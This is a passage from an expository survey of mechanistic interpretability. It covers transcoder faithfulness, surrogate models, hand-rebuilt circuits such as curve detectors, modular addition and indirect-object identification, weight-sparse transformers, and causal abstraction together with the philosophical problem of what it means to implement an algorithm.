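A layer's *Jacobian* is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at *p*, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature's Jacobian has a one in all nine places. Olah added a penalty to the training formula for the squared difference between the two:

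‖*J*(layer) − *J*(transcoder)‖²

In this case the penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry, even though the outputs match exactly. Three separate features can have the right Jacobian, but a single feature that writes the same amount to all three outputs cannot. When Olah trained the transcoder with the penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, though the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Calculating a full Jacobian takes a lot of computation for a large layer, so Olah compared the responses to small random changes instead.

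Olah presented this as a preliminary result, and matching Jacobians may not work as well elsewhere. A transcoder can reduce the penalty without computing its output the way the network does, by adding barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian without changing the output much. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain traces of all those concepts, and a readable model should probably leave most of these traces out.

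Real language models show signs of the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders and found many features whose input and output weights closely match those of a single neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these made up 6% to 37% of all features but 58% to 83% of feature activations. They matched the layer's Jacobian much better than the other features did. They were also more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, as expected of features that reflect something in the network.

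Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only these neuron-like features correspond stably to anything in the layer, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. With 32,000 features, about 78% of those that reappeared were neuron-like, but with a million features only 48% were. Some of the other features that reappeared may correspond to real structure spread over several neurons.

They also kept only each layer's most active neurons and applied a simple trained correction. This reproduced the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but it disturbed the model's final predictions less. How accurately a part reproduces a layer's output therefore doesn't reliably predict even how well the part will work once installed. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use the correction, had found neurons worse than transcoders on both measures.

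### Shortcuts across layers

The training penalty also encourages cross-layer transcoders to depart from the network's steps. It increases with the length of a feature's combined output weights. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, that length is √4 = 2 times the length for one layer, so the three extra layers only double the penalty before the tanh function reduces it further. A new feature in a later layer incurs the full penalty. The total penalty can therefore be lower when an early feature produces a late result directly than when the transcoder represents the steps in between.

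Researchers tested this on a network they had wired by hand to compute (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that two inputs differ. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), *g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

The second layer combines the comparisons using *i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), which gives 1 only when both pairs differ. Ordinary transcoders, each trained to imitate one layer, recovered both steps. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. It memorised the four input combinations that make the statement true and wrote the final answer directly from the first layer, giving the correct output on all 16 possible inputs.

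One commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions off-distribution, so the researchers should have shown an input on which the transcoder gives the wrong answer. Such inputs are easy to find for a shortcut of this type. A feature for one of the true combinations could be ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3), with the signs changed for the other three. For *a* = 2, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, the network computes *e* = 2 and outputs 1, but all four shortcut features give 0.

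The researchers replied that circuits can differ even if they give the same output for every input. The commenter's standard is enough for predicting outputs, but claiming that a model reasoned through an intermediate step requires the researchers' standard.

It is less clear how much this incentive affects real models. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had about the same number in each layer. The two types also produced different graphs of how Gemma 2 completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, but the ordinary one included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the cross-layer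 graph probably leaves out a real step.

The proposed cause is less certain than the effect. Another commenter had already tried penalising features separately for each layer they write to, while training transcoders for Qwen 3, and saw little difference in how activity was spread across layers. Ameisen and colleagues had themselves warned that cross-layer transcoders can hide real steps. In one of their examples, ordinary transcoders show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, but cross-layer transcoders do not.

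### One language model in place of another

All these methods require access to the target's weights, which the companies behind most widely used models do not release. Outsiders often study an open model and hope the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Nobody had trained any of these models to stand in for the others.

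The main test was BoolQ, a set of passages with true-or-false questions. For each prompt, the researchers calculated a model's *log-odds*, the log probability of "true" minus the log probability of "false". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds, which they call the sentence's *attribution*. Both quantities require only the probabilities that some companies provide to customers. For open models, the researchers also compared internal values. They scored agreement by *r*², the squared correlation, which is 1 if two models' values fall exactly on a sloped straight line when plotted against each other and 0 if they have no linear relation.

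| Level of fidelity | What the comparison covers | Median *r*² on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Effect of deleting each sentence | 0.451 |
| Mechanistic (open models only) | Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| | Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.843 |
| | How far that change points towards one answer | 0.201 |
| Cross-level | One model's attention against another's attributions | 0.002 |

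Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, so matching answers are weaker evidence that the models work alike than matching reasons are. For example, if a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and later says that it predates the Second World War, both models can correctly answer that the bridge existed in 1935 while relying on different sentences. Deleting one of the sentences tests whether each model needed it.

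The prediction score is also inflated because most of the models usually get the answer right. Suppose two models both have average log-odds of +5 when the answer is true and −5 when it is false, and each varies independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. If the two answers are equally common, the correlation is 25/(25 + 4) = 0.86 and *r*² is 0.74, even though neither model's confidence helps predict the other's once the answer is known.

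Chlenski and colleagues therefore separated the prompts by correct answer, and most of the gap disappeared:

| Prompts | Prediction *r*² | Attribution *r*² |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is true, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is false, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models were right, they agreed more about which sentences mattered than about how confident to be. Part of this reversal comes from keeping only correct answers, which restricts the log-odds to one side of zero and tends to lower their correlation. The result still rules out the simple conclusion that models agree on answers but not on reasons. The overall scores mostly show that models agree on which answer is right.

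The attribution score reflects more than chance or the general layout of the prompts. When the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among comparable parts of other prompts, the median fell to 0.175. Random variation between repeated runs would have left the score at 0.913 or higher, so it doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The disagreement was much greater for single words, where the median score was 0.168.

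A surrogate can be useful for some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage had most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. On the rest, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its picks were reliable.

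The researchers could check these guesses because they could delete sentences from GPT-4o's prompts too. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not give customers probabilities. An outsider cannot check a claim about a closed model's internal steps this way, however closely the open model's answers and attributions match the closed model's.

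## Circuits rebuilt by hand

Researchers set a transcoder's weights by training and then try to work out what it has learned. They can also start with a description of how part of a network works, write weights from that description, and check whether those weights do the same job as that part.

### The argument from rebuilding

The physicist Richard Feynman left the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" on a blackboard at Caltech before his death in 1988. Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* notes that synthetic biologists quote it often. Taken literally, the sentence is too strict, since astronomers understand a good deal about stars and cannot make one. But Charisius (2014), in *Synthetic Genes, Synthetic Cells*, suggests that Feynman was probably thinking of physical models.

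The sentence does not imply the converse, that whoever can create a thing understands it. Hamilton Smith, a Nobel laureate who was trying to build synthetic cells, expressed the converse only as a hope: "I hope that if we create that, we will understand." As a general rule it is false. Bakers made bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. A more careful version restricts how the maker works:

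1. The rebuilt part gives the same outputs as the original.
2. Its maker wrote it from a description of how the original works, without copying the original's weights or letting a training program adjust the new ones.
3. A part that meets both conditions works in the same way as the original.
4. Anyone who can build a working part from a true description of the original understands the original.

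The ban on copying and training rules out copied weights, behavioural clones and transcoders. Whether the outputs match depends on which inputs the maker tests. It is reasonable to infer that the person who wrote the description understands the part, but a technician could set the weights by following someone else's instructions and understand very little. The most doubtful assumption is that a part that works must work the same way as the original, because a part built on the add-and-subtract rule would match all the clock-face network's outputs while computing them differently.

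### Curve detectors

The best-known attempt to rebuild part of a network concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave seven arguments that some of its neurons detect curves. These neurons respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. As a photograph of a curve gradually rotates, one neuron stops responding and the next one starts. The seventh argument was that the researchers could write a set of curve detectors themselves.

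Their description came from reading the weights. The earliest neurons respond to small stripes and edges. Later neurons combine these into lines, then rough curves, and finally full curves. A curve detector has strong positive weights from line detectors placed along its curve, each matching the curve's angle at that point. For example, a detector for an arch adds up evidence for a rising line on the left, a level one at the top and a falling one on the right.

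Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used these ideas to build an artificial version from scratch. According to Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The natural circuit has about 50,000 weights, but detectors for different orientations are roughly rotated copies of each other, so one rule covers them all. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a trained network could have a short description, but this part of a network has a fairly short one, though it is unusually orderly. Olah reports that the team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons quite well, with much better coverage in the early layers.

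On synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did, but they did not reproduce the natural detectors' robustness to colour and texture. The researchers also found many smaller weights in the original whose role they did not understand. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found curve detectors that examining single neurons had missed. Gorton used sparse autoencoders, which learn to split a layer's activations into more readable features. The general description has held up better than the list of detectors, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar progression from colour contrast to lines to curves in a network with a very different architecture.

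Accounts differ on whether the hand-written neurons ever ran inside InceptionV1. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of research problems, states that the researchers inserted them and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but gives no figure. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) instead says that the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand and compared it with InceptionV1 on the same synthetic images. *Curve Circuits* also shows this kind of comparison, so there is good evidence that the artificial detectors work on their own, but much weaker evidence that they work inside InceptionV1.

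A replacement part that worked inside the network would be stronger evidence than one that worked alone, because researchers choose the inputs when they test a part alone. A curve detector that also responds to fur will pass if none of the test images contain fur. Inside the network, it would process every photograph, and its errors would affect the later neurons that use its output to detect circles and spirals. The size of its output also matters. Suppose a later neuron activates only when the outputs of two curve detectors total at least 3, and each natural detector outputs 2. Replacements that respond to the right curves but output only 1 each will not activate that neuron.

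Testing a replacement inside the network also measures how much performance is lost because of what the description leaves out. A commenter on *Zoom In* imagined reimplementing the 95% of a network that people understood and measuring how much performance they lost by discarding the other 5%. Such a measurement needs a baseline. If a classifier's accuracy falls only from 70% to 68% when someone removes its curve detectors, a replacement that brings it back to 69.5% has recovered most of the loss, but the rest of the network barely relied on curve detectors.

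### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks that add on a clock face test the assumption that a rebuilt part with the right outputs works as the original does. Given two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to *p* − 1, the network must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. Nanda and colleagues had worked out how one such network does this, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call its method the Clock:

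1. Represent each number *t* as a point on a circle, (cos *wt*, sin *wt*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number.
2. Multiply and add these coordinates to get the point for *a* + *b*:

   cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

   sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*
3. Score each possible answer *c*, and choose the one with the highest score:

   cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc* = cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

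With *k* = 1, the score is cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*. For *p* = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the sum is 7 and the right answer is 2:

| *c* | *a* + *b* − *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 |

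Zhong and colleagues used *p* = 59. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. Networks widen the gap by adding the scores from several circles with different values of *k*. An answer that is off by seven scores 0.994 with *k* = 17, but −0.62 with *k* = 3 and 0.19 with *k* = 44, so its total is 0.56, compared with 3 for the right answer.

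The Clock has to multiply the two inputs' coordinates, and attention can do this. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network whose attention was fixed, and it learned a different method, the Pizza. It also places the numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between the two points:

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. Its score for each answer is

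|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor makes the network less confident when the two numbers being added are far apart on the circle. With *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, both 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 have the answer 2, but the right answer scores 0.81 for the first pair and 0.31 for the second. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so the midpoint of each pair is the centre. A single-circle Pizza network therefore cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

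A researcher could therefore build a Clock by hand, find that its answers matched the Pizza network's, and be wrong about how that network adds. Comparing the scores behind the answers would reveal the mistake. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input's coordinates. The two inputs' effects had a similarity of 99% in the Pizza network, which starts by averaging the inputs, and 33% in a Clock network.

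Later work found that the two methods have more in common than these tests suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 14. Each remainder leaves several evenly spaced candidates, and only one fits both. Groups of neurons in the networks work similarly. In one group in a Pizza network, a neuron that activates strongly for a number also activates strongly for the numbers four above and four below it. Each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together pick out one. The same pattern appears in a Clock network.

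Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm depends on the level of description. Both combine several sets of evenly spaced candidates, but only the Clock multiplies the inputs' coordinates. The more general description is a real discovery about both networks, but a researcher needs the more detailed description to predict that one of the networks struggles with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

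### The circuit for the indirect object

Writing a language model's attention heads by hand is much harder than writing a curve detector, so researchers usually test a proposed circuit by running the model's own heads with the others disabled. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for GPT-2 small, using the naming task on which He and colleagues later compared the ten Pythia models. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 of its 144 heads, which does most of the work in three steps:

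1. At the second "John", some heads look back and record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
2. At the last word, other heads pick up this record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Those later heads, the *name movers*, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To measure performance, they subtracted the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Write *F*(*M*) for the average result of the whole model and *F*(*C*) for that of the circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests:

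- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| is small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit, so the circuit and the model also perform alike after losing the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* for which |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large, so each head makes a difference in at least some circumstances.

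Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can raise the score to 4 by itself. A circuit containing only the first is perfectly faithful because both it and the model score 4. But if someone disables the first mechanism in both, the model still scores 4 and the circuit scores 0, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both mechanisms passes this test. Disabling either mechanism alone would change nothing, so the minimality test lets researchers disable other components first. With one mechanism disabled, they can see that the other matters.

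GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the result fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The final circuit scored 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original result.

The circuit looked complete when researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when a search program looked for the heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, it found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole result. A simpler circuit that left out both the backup heads and the heads that push against the right name came within 0.1 of the model's result. That was closer than the full circuit came, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured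 the less complete account.

Knowing the mechanism helped the researchers predict a mistake. The model detects which name is repeated, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that some heads responded to the extra "Mary" in ways their analysis did not cover.

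These tests are better evidence of which heads matter than of what each head does. The heads keep their trained weights, so a circuit can pass all three tests even if a researcher has mislabelled half its heads. The MLP layers also keep running. The model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is disabled, yet the description does not explain what the MLP layers contribute. Replacing the heads with hand-written ones would test the labels too.

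Faithfulness scores also depend on the sentences used for testing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, each containing 5% of the model's connections. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on versions with filler text and −0.62 on versions with a third person. A circuit found on the filler versions scored higher on the ordinary sentences, at 0.33. The method probably failed to find a good circuit of that size, since the first circuit scored poorly even on the sentences used to find it. The results therefore do not refute Wang and colleagues' circuit, which came from a different procedure, but they show that a circuit's score on one type of sentence is a poor guide to its score on another.

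### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also make circuits easier to describe by changing how they train the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to stay at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models of similar ability.

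One task is to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is frozen at its average activation, and the model does badly when only the circuit is frozen. A person could plausibly write out a mechanism this small by hand.

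Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

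Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Because the researchers derived this weakness from the sparse model's mechanism, the failure is evidence that understanding a sparse model can carry over to a dense one. However, a dense model might lose track of brackets in a long list for some other reason, so the shared failure does not prove that it averages the brackets too.

For more direct evidence, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, small learned maps that translate between its activations and a dense model's. They also trained the sparse model so that a run switching between the two models would give the dense model's outputs. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with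 a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

The bridge experiments show that the dense model contains a signal for the type of mark, and that this signal affects its answer. They do not show that the dense model creates or uses the signal through the same few connections as the sparse model, since the bridges and the sparse model were both fitted to the dense one. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they chose the circuits they interpreted in detail because those looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so they do not expect to build leading models this way. They suggest training sparse models to match a dense one on narrow but important subjects, such as deception.

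Explanations of single weights do not seem to carry over from sparse models to dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, but that this is not true of dense models. A dense model may still follow the same broad steps but spread each one over many weights. Until researchers intervene on the dense model itself, the sparse circuit explains only how the dense model might work.

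## When a network can be said to run an algorithm

The claim that a network adds by the Clock method means that something in its activations corresponds to the method's steps. Someone has to specify that correspondence, and the claim is worthless if any correspondence counts. Philosophers faced this problem in the 1980s when they asked what makes it true that a brain, or any other object, runs a program.

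### Rocks and walls

In 1988 Hilary Putnam offered a proof that an ordinary rock runs every program of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, so in seven minutes it goes through ABABABA. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside radiation and gravity keep changing it slightly. Call its condition during the first minute *s*₁, during the second *s*₂, and so on, and define

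*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

*b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

The rock then goes through *abababa*, as the program requires. Grouping the same seven conditions differently would make it run a different program.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion about a wall in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002), an address first published in 1990. He argued that on the textbook definition of computation, the wall is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation is something an observer assigns, unlike mass, which is a physical feature. He conceded that a stricter definition could probably rule out the claim that walls run WordStar, but held that an observer would still be assigning the computation.

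Chalmers replied that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. Putnam's grouping describes only a single run. If a lorry had shaken the rock at 12:03, *b* might not have followed *a*. On Chalmers's definition, a system runs a program only if every transition in the program has a reliable counterpart in the system, including transitions that never occur. There is no reason to think the wall's molecules would have moved appropriately if someone had pressed a different key.

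Chalmers then showed that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose a machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and keeps a list of its inputs. Another program tests whether each number is prime, then prints 0 regardless. Each history of inputs leaves the machine in a different state, so one can match that state to the one the prime-testing program would have reached after the same inputs. (A dial with spare settings can stand for any states that no input reaches.) The match holds for every possible sequence of inputs, so the machine counts as testing for primes although it only keeps a list.

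Chalmers's remedy was to describe programs as having states with several parts, and to require that each part occupy its own region of the system and vary independently. The list-keeping machine has no such parts. To fake them, it would need each part to record the histories of all the others, so a fake with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers warned that the parts must be kept separate, because if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system's state could determine the value of each part, the requirement would reduce to the weaker one. Chalmers left open how far the requirement could safely be relaxed.

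### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study networks now use a condition much like Chalmers's, called *causal abstraction*. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use it to define when a simple, understandable algorithm is a true account of a network. The algorithm is written as a set of variables with a rule for working out each one from the others. An *alignment map* assigns each variable to part of the network's activations and specifies which activations correspond to each of its values.

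Write τ for the translation from the network's states into the algorithm's. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input *x* and every intervention *i* that the map covers,

τ(network run on *x* with *i*) = algorithm run on τ(*x*) with τ(*i*)

Intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Researchers mostly test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a *base* input, replace some of its activations with those from a *source* input, make the matching swap in the algorithm's variable, and compare the two outputs. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

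A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study abstract thought in infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a "yes", and so do a circle with a square and a smile with a frown. Two diamonds and a smile with a frown get a "no". The obvious algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (*B*₁) and whether the second pair matches (*B*₂), then answers "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

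Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a network for this task that is small enough to work through by hand. Each picture is a 0 or a 1, and the first layer has four neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and *h*₃ + *h*₄ does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute

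*y* = |(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₃ + *h*₄)| − 0.99 × (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄)

and the network answers "no" if *y* is above zero and "yes" otherwise. The alignment map assigns *B*₁ to *h*₁ and *h*₂ together, and reads it as "same" when the two activations are equal. It assigns *B*₂ to *h*₃ and *h*₄ in the same way. One interchange then goes as follows:

1. The base input is (1, 1, 0, 1), where only the first pair matches. The activations are (0, 0, 0, 1), so *y* = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the network answers "no".
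2. The source input is (0, 1, 1, 1), where the first pair does not match. Here *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = 1.
3. The researcher reruns the base input with *h*₁ and *h*₂ set to the source's values. The activations become (0, 1, 0, 1), so *y* = 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 and the network answers "yes".
4. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm. *B*₁ is now "different", *B*₂ is still "different", and the algorithm also answers "yes".

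The network agrees with the algorithm on all 16 × 16 = 256 choices of base and source for *B*₁. If someone instead assigned *B*₁ to *h*₁ alone, the two would agree on only 11 swaps in 16, or 69%, because *h*₁ stays at zero for the pair (0, 1). The accuracy therefore depends on both the algorithm and the map, so a low score may only mean that the map is wrong.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that computes "*p* and *q*" using two neurons:

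*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*, *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base input is *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and the source input is *p* = 1, *q* = 1. In the algorithm, replacing the base's *p* with the source's makes both statements true. In the network, replacing the base's *h*₁ with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". The swap fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which leaves a mixture of *p* and *q* in each neuron. If the researcher rotates both sets of activations back by 20 degrees, swaps the first number and rotates the result forward again, the total is 1.88 and the network answers "true".

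Their method, *distributed alignment search*, trains a rotation so that swaps in the network produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. For a network trained on hierarchical equality, Geiger, Wu and colleagues could not find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables perfectly, but they found a rotation with 100% accuracy. They concluded that the network "truly implements" the algorithm.

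Another of their experiments shows that even 100% alignment can mislead. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. A variable for whether the first word implies the second again aligned perfectly. But they could split the aligned activations into one part for each word, so the model had apparently stored the two words side by side. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them. The activations for the equality task could not be split this way, which is better evidence that the network represents the relation itself.

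*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that an average score below 100% does not show which inputs the algorithm describes faithfully. A score of 90% could come from an algorithm that fits nine tenths of the inputs perfectly and the rest not at all. The paper proposes sorting inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps succeed.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Chalmers accepted that one system can run several computations at once, as an ordinary computer does, and Shagrir has examined whether other definitions could avoid this. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the algorithms that pass the usual tests for a neural network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input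 is on.

They first ran every possible sub-network alone, with everything else deleted, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The activations often allow more than one label. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. It is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as "true", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. The labels also have to fit the neurons that come later, which rules some out. Even so, the circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 altogether.

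Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. XOR can be written as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and 56 such formulas are short enough to fit the network. The researchers tested only two. After leaving out redundant variants, they found 159 mappings with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

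They then repeated the searches on many networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, lowered both counts, probably because it left fewer spare neurons. Adding gates beyond four made no significant difference.

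The explanations disagree less than the circuit counts suggest, because a working circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as another circuit. The search also checked only whether each circuit works alone. Wang and colleagues' completeness test for the naming circuit would probably have eliminated many of them. The mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed a test that involves intervening on the whole network.

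XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so it is unusually easy to find many different explanations that fit it. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which should rule out more explanations, but it also has vastly more neurons, which should make more explanations possible. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

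Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not always need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers state which possibilities they cannot distinguish with their measurements. For the neuron that outputs 0, 1 or 2, a researcher could say that its activation rises with the number of inputs that are on. This is true whether the neuron is called an OR gate or an AND gate.

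### When the map does the work

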